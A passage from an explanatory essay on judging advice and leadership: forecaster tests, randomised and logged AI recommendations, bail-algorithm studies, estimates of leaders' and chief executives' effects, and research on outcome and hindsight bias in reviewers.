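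There are tests that ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) found in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that these tests must use predictions that depend on data not yet available. An adviser would have to state now what they would predict next year after each possible course of events. Sandroni and Shmaya found a test that needs only ordinary forecasts, but it assumes that the order of events does not affect their probability. This assumption is implausible for wars or negotiations, where each event changes the odds of the next.

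Comparing two forecasters is much easier than testing one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, showed that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, within a fixed time and to any desired precision. The test uses the likelihood ratio, multiplying odds in the same way a leader can to compare a 60% adviser with a guesser. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), the test can fail to identify the informed expert only when the other expert's forecasts were close to the informed expert's.

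Babichenko suggests a remedy based on this difference between forecasts and decisions. The public could ask both the leader and the adviser to forecast the result of the option the leader takes, then compare their squared errors. An adviser who doesn't yet know the leader's choice would give one forecast for each option. The better-informed party would win by forecasting honestly, and the leader would no longer have to choose badly to show that they are better informed.

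The remedy works in the model because the better-informed party knows more about every option. A real adviser might understand the leader's favourite plan very well but barely understand the alternative. The adviser's forecasts would then look excellent but be unreliable for comparing the two plans.

Letting the two sides take turns as leader would avoid this problem, as Babichenko also notes, because the public could compare their results directly. But both sides would need to face enough decisions of similar difficulty.

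### What randomness buys

Chance can reveal the value of advice that the leader would otherwise reject. Suppose that whenever the leader and an adviser disagree, the leader draws lots, with a known probability p of following the advice. The value of following it over n such decisions can be estimated with the inverse-probability estimator:

value of following the advice = (1/n) × sum of (result / p) over the decisions where the leader followed it

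value of the leader's own choice = (1/n) × sum of (result / (1 − p)) over the other decisions

Dividing each observed result by the probability of seeing it makes up for the results nobody saw. If the leader had a 20% chance of following the advice, its result appears only one time in five, so it counts five times when it does appear. This makes the estimate correct on average. The following example has four decisions, with results on a scale from 0 to 10.

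| Chance of following the advice | What the lot decided | Result | Counts towards the advice | Counts towards the leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Advice | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 50% | Leader's choice | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 80% | Advice | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | Leader's choice | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Average over four decisions | | | 5.25 | 4.25 |

The advice looks better by one point. But if the last lot had gone the other way and the advice had also led to a result of 4, that result would have counted as 20. The estimated value of following the advice would then have been 10.25, which is above the top of the scale, and the leader's own choices would have averaged 3.

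With so few decisions, the estimate depends mostly on how the random assignment turns out. Suppose following the advice succeeds 60% of the time, the leader's own choice succeeds 50% of the time, and a fair coin decides which to follow. After 20 disagreements, the margin of error on the difference is about 65 percentage points in either direction. Comparing the success rates of the two groups instead lowers it to about 43 points, because this removes the error caused by chance differences in group size. Ben-Michael and colleagues refine the estimate by first predicting each result and then weighting only the prediction errors. This helps when the predictions are good, but nobody has good predictions for most strategic decisions.

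The less often the leader follows the advice, the more decisions it takes to estimate how well the advice works. If the leader follows it 10% of the time instead of 50%, estimating its 60% success rate equally precisely with the basic formula takes almost seven times as many decisions. If the leader would never follow a certain kind of advice, its value can't be estimated, however much data there is.

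### Major life choices decided by a coin

The economist Steven Levitt persuaded thousands of people to let chance influence important decisions. For about a year from January 2013, people struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin on a website. For most questions, heads meant making a change. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. He surveyed the participants two and six months after their tosses.

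People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months, on a ten-point scale, than people who didn't. But people who quit their jobs may differ from those who stay in many other ways. The coin solves this problem because those who got heads and those who got tails were alike on average before the toss. Not everyone obeyed it. On important questions, heads raised the share who had made the change after six months by only 11 percentage points. Levitt therefore divided the coin's effect on happiness by its effect on behaviour:

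effect of the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Dividing a gap of about 0.24 points in happiness by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.65. The formula assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the decision.

If people who are truly torn between two options choose well, neither option should be better for them on average. Levitt's participants did better when they made the change, which suggests that they had been too cautious. The experiment revealed a probable flaw in this class of decisions, but it did not show whether any one person had chosen wrongly.

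The coin-toss study also shows that estimates become very imprecise when the toss barely changes what people do. Two months after the toss, heads had raised the share who moved house by just 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by so small a number gave an estimated effect of 56 points on the ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

Levitt's result applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, and many participants were fans of his work. Participants reported their own happiness, and not all of them replied. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, compared participants' replies with reports from their friends. It found that those who had followed the coin were about six percentage points more likely to answer the two-month survey.

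### Bail and the missing outcomes

A judge who jails someone before trial creates the same gap in the evidence as a leader who rejects advice, because nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label". *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a program trained on such records learns about the kind of people judges chose to release. It may be wrong about the rest.

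*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of court cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Since the two judges' defendants are alike on average, researchers can have an algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. The remaining 80 were all released, so researchers know what they did afterward and can compare their crime rate with that of the strict judge's 80.

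Using such comparisons, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They acknowledged that judges may care about more than the crime the algorithm predicts, such as violence or racial inequity. An algorithm could therefore predict crime better than judges do and still make decisions they would have good reason to reject. In a later paper, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

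Comparing a lenient judge with a strict one works only when the algorithm is the stricter party. For people whom even the lenient judge jailed, researchers have to fill in the missing outcomes, and *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for doing so rests on assumptions nobody can verify. Strategic decisions don't allow even this limited comparison, because nobody assigns similar crises at random to lenient and strict presidents.

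Randomising who sees the advice solves part of the problem. In the Wisconsin bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not count how many people had to post cash bail unnecessarily, but they could measure whether the risk score changed that number. Suppose judges without the score release 60 out of every 100 people who then behave well, and judges with the score release 63 such people out of every 100. Randomisation makes the groups alike, so both contain the same number of people who would behave well if released. The number who posted bail unnecessarily must therefore be three lower with the score, though nobody knows whether it fell from 20 to 17 or from 10 to 7.

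### Recording AI advice without showing it

An organisation can also ask an AI system for a recommendation on every decision and record it without showing it to the leader. This costs little, and the advice cannot mislead the leader. If the organisation records the advice before the result is known, nobody can later adjust it to fit the outcome.

The Wisconsin trial included such a log. In 943 hearings the judge did not see the formula's recommendation, but the researchers had it on file, and it differed from the judge's decision in 284 of them. In 195 of these, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it, so the researchers could see how that person behaved. In the other 89, the judge demanded bail and the formula would not have. The judge was right to demand it only if the person would have misbehaved without it, which could be true of anywhere from none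 to all of the 89. Without other evidence, the difference between the judge's and the formula's error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range of almost 19 percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining the hearings in which the judge did not see the recommendation with those in which the judge did. They concluded that the formula alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting who would miss court or commit a new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for people who would have behaved well without it.

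A log of strategic advice would leave more disagreements unresolved than a log of loan decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the problem with loans. If an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the lender can check who was right from the repayment record. If it would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there is no repayment record to check. The lender still knows what a refusal leads to, since a loan that was never made cannot default. A president doesn't know what either attacking or waiting would lead to without trying it, so disagreements in both directions stay unresolved.

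Suppose an AI system records advice on 50 decisions, and the leader succeeds in 30 of them. The advice matches the leader's choice in 35 decisions, 21 of which succeed. In the other 15, the leader rejected the advice, which could have succeeded every time or never. The success rate from always following the advice could therefore have been anywhere from 42% to 72%, compared with the leader's 60%.

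Similar decisions in which the leader followed the advice may not be reliable evidence of what the rejected advice would have achieved. D'Amour warns that people may act on information that nobody wrote down. If a leader rejected the advice because of a private conversation with a foreign minister, for example, a decision that looks similar on paper would be a poor guide.

The log shows how often the AI system disagrees with the leader and on what kinds of decisions. If the system also gave forecasts for the option the leader chose, evaluators can score those forecasts. But the log cannot show whether the leader would have followed the advice.

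### Which strategic decisions could be left to chance

Levitt's participants consented, and most of them were choosing for themselves. Governments and companies choose for other people, so they need a better reason to draw lots. The case for doing so is strongest when the leader cannot tell which option is better, is willing to defend either one in public, and can reverse the choice if it goes badly. A company could randomly choose which of two similar cities to enter first. A ministry that can't afford to start a programme everywhere at once could draw lots for the regions that go first. If a leader thinks one option has a 51% chance of success and the other 50%, tossing a coin instead of taking the better one lowers the chance of success only from 51% to 50.5%.

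The US government could not have justified tossing a coin to decide whether to bomb the compound in Abbottabad, because chance is not a reason anyone could give the relatives of the dead. The same objection applies to starting a war or abandoning an ally. These choices are also hard to reverse, and a government that admitted to making them at random would lose the trust of its citizens and allies.

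Randomising whether the leader sees an adviser's recommendation is easier to justify, because a person still makes every decision. The trials that gave strategists AI help did this, and D'Amour calls it "a clever choice" for high-stakes settings. It measures whether offering the advice helps, which a leader needs to know before deciding whether to use an AI system. But randomising is defensible only while there is real doubt about whether the advice helps. Once an adviser has proved useful, withholding a warning during a crisis could lead to deaths.

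If the leader drew lots only between options that seemed about equally good, the results would provide little evidence about advice the leader strongly rejects, which is where a better adviser could make the most difference. The leader could follow such advice 5% of the time, but each result would then count 20 times in the estimate, and the leader would have to act against their own judgment.

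## What the track records of leaders and chief executives show

Economists have estimated how much of a leader's record is due to skill by studying cases where chance removed a head of government, along with long records of growth, profits and sports results. They look at results over a leader's whole time in office instead of at single decisions. This gives them more data, since a country reports its growth every year.

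### Leaders who died in office

Comparing growth before and after a change of leader can mislead, because leaders are more likely to lose office when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. Growth did not predict when these deaths happened. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of death. They checked whether growth changed more than it usually does in the same country.

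Growth changed more after leaders died than it would have if leaders made no difference, and the size of the excess shows how much leaders differ. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year. If leaders made no difference, the change between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6²/5 = 14.4. The actual variance was about 31% higher, an excess of 4.5. Each change involves two leaders, the one who died and the successor, so each accounts for about 2.25. The square root of that is 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 16% larger.

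On average, growth barely changed when a leader died, because some successors did better and others did worse. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken found larger effects among autocrats, with a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changing annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. They found no detectable effect in democracies.

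A leader's sudden death can also disrupt a country, whoever takes over. The results generally held when Jones and Olken left out the first year or two after the death, which makes disruption a less likely explanation. They repeated the test on dates five or six years earlier, when no leader had died, and found nothing unusual.

A second study by Jones and Olken, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared successful assassinations of leaders with failed attempts from 1875 to 2004. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries, but luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than when the attempt failed. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. Removing a leader can therefore change a country's course,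 but this doesn't show whether that leader had made good decisions.

### Reshuffling leaders' terms

Deaths in office are too rare to use for studying mayors or company bosses. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) developed a four-step test that needs only each leader's dates in office and a yearly result, such as growth.

1. Give each leader the average result from their time in office, and calculate how much of the variation in yearly results these averages explain.
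2. Put each country's leaders in a random order, keeping the length of each term the same.
3. Calculate how much the averages explain with these false dates.
4. Repeat the reshuffling many times, and count how often the false dates explain more than the real ones.

Suppose a country grew by 4%, 4% and 1% in three successive years. Leader A served for the first two and leader B for the third. Their averages, 4% and 1%, explain all of the variation in growth. If B had served first and A for the next two years, B's average would be 4% and A's 2.5%, and the averages would explain only 25% of the variation. With one country, the better fit of the actual order could easily be a coincidence, so Berry and Fowler combine many countries, cities, companies or teams.

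Reshuffling leaders' terms is necessary because even randomly assigned terms can seem to explain a lot. When Berry and Fowler assigned American mayors' terms at random, the mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth, and the real terms explained no more than that. Random terms can produce this result because some cities grow faster than others for decades and good years tend to come together, so the years in any block will resemble each other.

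The following table gives some of their results. The last column is a rough estimate from their simulations of leaders with known true effects.

| Leaders and result | Variation explained by real terms | Average for reshuffled terms | Share of reshuffles that explained more | Estimated share due to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% | 24% |
| Autocracies only | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 23% |
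| Democracies only | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% | 0% |
| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 18% |
| US governors, employment | 45.0% | 50.1% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% | 0% |
| American football (NFL) coaches, wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% | 21% |
| Basketball (NBA) coaches, wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% | 30% |

Berry and Fowler used a different method and data going back to 1876, and also estimated that each standard deviation of quality in a world leader adds about 1.5 points of growth. Getting similar estimates from two methods with different weaknesses is good evidence that national leaders affect growth. Governors affected how much revenue their states raised and how much federal aid they got, but not income or employment. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the six outcomes tested, including crime.

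Berry and Fowler tested whether chief executives affected nine measures at nearly 600 large American companies and found a significant effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held. If chief executives made no difference and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. Coaches, by contrast, affected wins in all six sports competitions studied.

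Leading can require skill even when the test result is zero, because leaders, like senior advisers, have already been selected for skill and may differ little from one another. The test also can't reliably detect leader effects that account for only about 5% of the variation. Berry and Fowler's results for democracies and companies are therefore compatible with small differences between leaders, and with much larger differences between those leaders and people who would never have been chosen.

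### Estimating one leader's contribution

Leaders can matter as a group even when nobody can tell which of them were good. Jones and Olken combined 57 leaders' deaths to detect a difference that they could not have detected in a single case. An evaluator judging one president has only that president's years in office to go on.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each national leader contributed to economic growth between 1951 and 2014. They adapted a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores. First they subtracted the region's average growth in each year, so that leaders got no credit for a regional boom. They also corrected for growth under the country's other leaders, since some countries grow fast whoever is in charge. Finally, they pulled each leader's result towards the average, a correction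 called shrinkage, because an extreme result is usually partly luck.

Suppose a country grows 3 percentage points a year faster than its region during a president's six years in office. In simulations by Easterly and Pennings, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for leaders' true effects and 5 points for luck in a single year. With those values, and leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the best estimate of the president's contribution is as follows:

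- The variance due to differences between leaders is 1.5² = 2.25.
- The variance due to luck is 5² = 25 in a single year, but only 25/6 = 4.17 in an average over six years.
- The shrinkage factor is the share of the total variance that comes from leaders: 2.25 / (2.25 + 4.17) = 0.35.
- The estimated contribution is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points a year.

About two of the three extra points are probably luck. The estimate of the president's true contribution, 1.05 points, is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.35) = 1.21 points. It has a 95% chance of lying between −1.3 and +3.4 points, so the president may well have slowed growth. To rule out that possibility at the usual standard, the country would have had to grow 6.8 points a year faster than its region for six years.

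Twenty years in office would raise the shrinkage factor to 0.64, and an advantage of 2.7 points would be enough. But when one person rules for decades, there are few years under other leaders for comparison. Robert Mugabe governed Zimbabwe for about two-thirds of the years in the data, which makes it hard to separate his effect from the country's.

In the simulations, using a leader's average growth to estimate the leader's contribution gave a typical error of 3.22 points, because all the luck is counted as skill. Ignoring growth and assuming that every leader was equally good gave a typical error of 1.50 points. The shrunken estimate lowered this to 1.28, so even the best use of the data reduced the error by only about 15% compared with ignoring it.

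### Who stands out

Of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete growth data, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the effects of only 44 (about 7%) from zero, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. Because their method shrinks the estimates toward zero, this share is not comparable to the 5% that an ordinary significance test would produce by chance. If the method's assumptions are right, each of the 44 has at least a 97.5% chance of having moved growth in the direction estimated, so at most about one should be misclassified as positive or negative.

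Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until 1980, ranks highest. Growth per person averaged almost 10% a year under him, and Easterly and Pennings estimate that he contributed 3.25 percentage points of that. Raoul Cédras, the general whose 1991 coup in Haiti led other countries to impose crippling sanctions, ranks lowest. Chad's economy did even worse under Goukouni Oueddei, shrinking by about 16% a year for three years, but growth in Chad varies so much that Easterly and Pennings could not rule out bad luck.

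Only 15 of the 44 leaders were among the 25 best or 25 worst by average growth. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, is not among the 44. China's growth was volatile and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are on the negative list, partly because Easterly and Pennings compared the United States with a region that included Europe, which was then growing fast.

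Autocrats are no easier to judge than democratic leaders, because although their abilities seem to vary somewhat more, growth in autocracies is almost twice as volatile. With the figures Easterly and Pennings estimated from real data, the shrinkage factor after six years would be about 0.31 for an autocrat and 0.49 for the leader of an established democracy. Rizio and Skali (2020) studied autocrats from 1858 to 2010 and found that those whose countries grew faster than average were only as common as they would be by chance.

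The names on the list depend on debatable choices. Assuming that leaders affect growth only after a year's delay lowers the share who stand out from 6.8% to 5.1%, and using an older version of the growth data lowers it to 3.7%. Some autocracies also exaggerate their growth. More importantly, the method gives too little credit to leaders who changed their countries permanently, as Easterly and Pennings acknowledge in the cases of Deng and Nelson Mandela. Any growth that a leader's reforms cause after the leader leaves is credited to the successors. *Leader value added* (2025), the journal version of the study, uses a more robust way of calculating the uncertainty and again finds that few leaders stand out.

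Sports coaches have much clearer records, but even they take years to judge. Berry and Fowler's data, which end in 2016, cover 17 seasons of Bill Belichick coaching the New England Patriots. His win rate was 18 percentage points higher than an average coach's would have been against the same opponents. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 football leagues in which all coaches were equally good. Only five of those leagues had a coach with a record as good as Belichick's over 17 seasons, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

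Adam Walsh had the best first season in the league's history in 1945, but at least one coach matched it in 62% of the simulated leagues. No coach's first four seasons were good enough to rule out luck, though Paul Brown's first five were. A president's single four-year term gives an evaluator much less evidence than four seasons of coaching, in which a team plays many games under fixed rules and everyone agrees on who won.

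### The dispute over chief executives

Researchers have argued for decades about how much of a company's performance depends on its chief executive. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is profit as a share of what the company owns. They estimate how much of the variation in this return comes from the year, the industry and the company, and attribute any remaining differences between chief executives' tenures to the chief executives. Many estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15% of the variation.

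In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza argued that most of the apparent effect of chief executives on company profits was luck. In Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication, he explained that the average chief executive serves for only about four years, which may be too short for good and bad luck to even out. According to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Fitza first found that chief executives appeared to explain 17.7% of the variation in profits at 1,425 American companies. When he replaced the profits with random numbers, chief executives still appeared to explain 13.3%. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

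The apparent effect in random data comes from the number of averages being fitted. Quigley and Graffin repeated the analysis with 1,399 companies, 3,627 chief executives and 20,348 yearly results. If every company already has its own average, giving every chief executive one too adds 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 numbers that can adjust to fit the data. If the data are pure noise, each explains 1/20,348 of the variation on average, so together they explain 11%, which is what Quigley and Graffin found. Their figure is lower than Fitza's mainly because they left out chief executives who served for only one year.

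Quigley and Graffin argued that Fitza had subtracted too much. Random data consist entirely of noise, but only about half of the variation in real profits is unexplained, so there is less noise for the averages to fit. A standard correction lowered the effect in random data to zero and left 13% in the real data. They preferred a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives' results differ beyond what yearly noise would produce. It gave an effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

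They were right about the subtraction, but how long luck lasts matters more. Fitza's random numbers, which Quigley and Graffin also used, are drawn anew each year. A multilevel model can remove such luck because it averages out over a tenure. Real luck can last for years. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Another chief executive might benefit from a product that a predecessor developed. If such luck lasts for most of a tenure, the model's estimate of the chief executive's contribution includes it.

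Quigley and Graffin acknowledged that they had not solved this problem, but thought that lasting luck would probably cancel out, since it can hide a distinctive performance as easily as create one. Luck does cancel out in the average, but the CEO effect measures variation, which independent luck increases. Suppose two chief executives have skill worth +2 and two have skill worth −2, and in each pair one has lasting luck worth +2 and the other −2. Their results are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Luck has hidden the skill of two of them, but the variance of the results is 8 and the variance of skill is 4, so the measured effect is twice as large as it should be.

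Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. The reshuffling test supports him, because runs of good or bad years unrelated to changes of chief executive affect real and reshuffled terms equally. Quigley et al. (2021) still described the effect as "meaningfully large", but the high estimates depend on crediting chief executives with lasting luck, and the test that best avoids this finds no effect on return on assets.

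### Advisers are further from the result

Emílio Médici, who ruled Brazil from 1969 to 1974, is eighth on Easterly and Pennings's list of the best leaders for growth. Yet people often credit the boom of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. The growth data cannot show which of them deserves the credit, because they were in office at the same time. Easterly and Pennings deliberately assume that everything ministers and central bankers achieve is due to the leader.

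An adviser's contribution is even harder to estimate than a leader's. In the earlier example, leaders' effects on growth had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Suppose that a third of this, 0.5 points, is the standard deviation of their advisers' effects, and that good advisers are no more likely than bad ones to work for able leaders. Advisers then account for 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance of 2.25. If the country grows 3 points a year faster than its region for six years, the best estimate of the adviser's contribution is

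3 × 0.25 / (2.25 + 4.17) ≈ 0.12 points a year

compared with 1.05 for the leader and adviser together. More years with the same leader would help only a little. Luck eventually averages out, but the leader's own ability does not, so the shrinkage factor for the adviser could never exceed 0.25/2.25 = 0.11.

Working with different leaders would help more. If the adviser served ten leaders in ten unrelated countries for six years each, the factor would rise to 0.29, still below the 0.35 for one leader after six years. No human adviser has a career like that, but an AI system could advise ten governments at once. They would all have to use the same version for six years, however, and governments that chose it might differ from the others in ways that also affect growth.

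## How people judge decisions once they know the result

Growth and profit figures can't separate an adviser's contribution from the leader's ability and from luck, so an evaluator might instead ask people to judge the decisions directly. Boards, voters and historians do this routinely, but nearly always after they know what happened. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge distorts judgment by showing people the same decision with different results.

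### Outcome bias

In the first of five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk in both versions and had been told to rate the quality of the thinking.

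Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, after registering their hypotheses and analyses. Each participant saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. The gaps in the original experiment were smaller, at 0.53 and 0.21 standard deviations, perhaps because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

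Many people show outcome bias even though they reject it in principle. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether they ought to consider the result when judging a decision. Seven said no, but the result still affected their ratings. In the replication, only 44 people said the result should not matter, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations between good and bad outcomes. Most of the others thought they should take the outcome into account. Some may have meant the outcomes that were possible when the decision was made, which do matter, but others probably believed that operating was a bad decision if the patient died.

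Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. The result of the option he turned down also affected their ratings. If he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Even an evaluator who could see how the rejected option in a strategic decision would have turned out could therefore be misled by luck in that result too.

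The experiment most like choosing an adviser involved 111 students in a class on decision-making. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the four versions, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the evenly split one. A black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. Participants tended to favour the student who switched after a red card. When the student drew red both times, 13 participants became more willing to let that student decide for them again and one became less willing. When the student drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

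Neither the bypass study nor its replication included people who saw no result, so they cannot show whether good results raise people's ratings of a decision or bad results lower them. *Skill, luck, and company performance*, a master's thesis by Hamers (2021), added such a group. Business students in Lisbon read about risky decisions at the engineering firm ABB, followed by a good result, a bad one or none. They rated the decisions equally highly after a good result or none, and lower after a bad one. If this is typical, unlucky advisers lose more from outcome bias than lucky ones gain. But this is one small piece of evidence, and the students may have found ABB's decisions reasonable to begin with. A good result might raise ratings more when the decision looks foolish.

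Professionals with money at stake also react to luck. A coach can learn very little from a basketball game decided by a point or two, because one bounce of the ball could have reversed the result. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, who found that coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research in which people's trust in financial agents depended on the results of risky investments, even though chance alone had determined those results.

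### Hindsight bias

Evaluators who resist judging a decision by its result may still misjudge how predictable the result was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students a 150-word passage about a real event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them for the probability of four possible endings. One group did not know the real ending. Each of four other groups read that a different ending was the true one.

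In an experiment by Fischhoff, students who didn't know how a conflict had ended gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, and made four such comparisons each time. In all 24 comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

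Some of that increase could be sensible, since an event that happened is more likely to have been probable. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another group guessed the answers of students who didn't know the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Learning from events cannot justify these errors, because both groups were asked about judgments made without knowing the ending.

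Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 if they believed the British had won, 4.3 if they knew no ending and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won. This is a serious problem for process-based evaluation, which depends on deciding what evidence a leader should have noticed. A reviewer who knows that an attack happened will easily find the report that pointed to it, and may forget how many other reports pointed elsewhere. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says the idea for these experiments came partly from Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which analysed how people came to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

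Advisers' memories of their own advice are unreliable for the same reason. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred and underestimated those they had given to events that hadn't.

*Hindsight bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on the subject, but attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021. Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons,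 according to *Hindsight Bias* (2025). The other failure, from 2024, has a similar title and a nearly identical description of its result, so the two may not be independent. Chen's team also replicated a related experiment from 1977, with an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary too much for an evaluator to correct a verdict by subtracting Fischhoff's 10.8 points.

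### Expert reviewers

The most thorough tests of experienced professionals, rather than students, come from medicine. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) collected 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the harm, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They divided the cases at random into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

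Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. Severity made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study came to some harm, so these results don't measure the gap in ratings between disaster and success, which could be larger.

*Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* describes an experiment closer to public policy. In it, a dam manager decided to hold back excess water instead of releasing it. The researchers varied whether the forecast made this the right decision by expected value, and separately varied whether heavy rain fell. They found strong outcome bias among the members of the public they simulated. Caplan and colleagues' study is more worrying for anyone who hopes hiring experts will solve the problem,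 because its reviewers were judging their own profession's work.

### How much reviewers agree

Expert reviewers also disagree with one another. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died in seven American veterans' hospitals. They judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that the doctors did not all agree. A critique in APSF (2001), an anaesthesia safety foundation's newsletter, nonetheless described the 6% as reassuringly close to the 8% in an earlier study.

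Similar totals can hide complete disagreement about individual cases. If two reviewers each picked 6% of the deaths at random, their totals would match. They would also give the same verdict on 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89% of deaths, because both would call nearly all of them unpreventable. Researchers therefore use measures of inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different people rate the same cases. One of these, kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance:

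kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The random reviewers would have a kappa of zero, and reviewers who always agreed would have a kappa of one.

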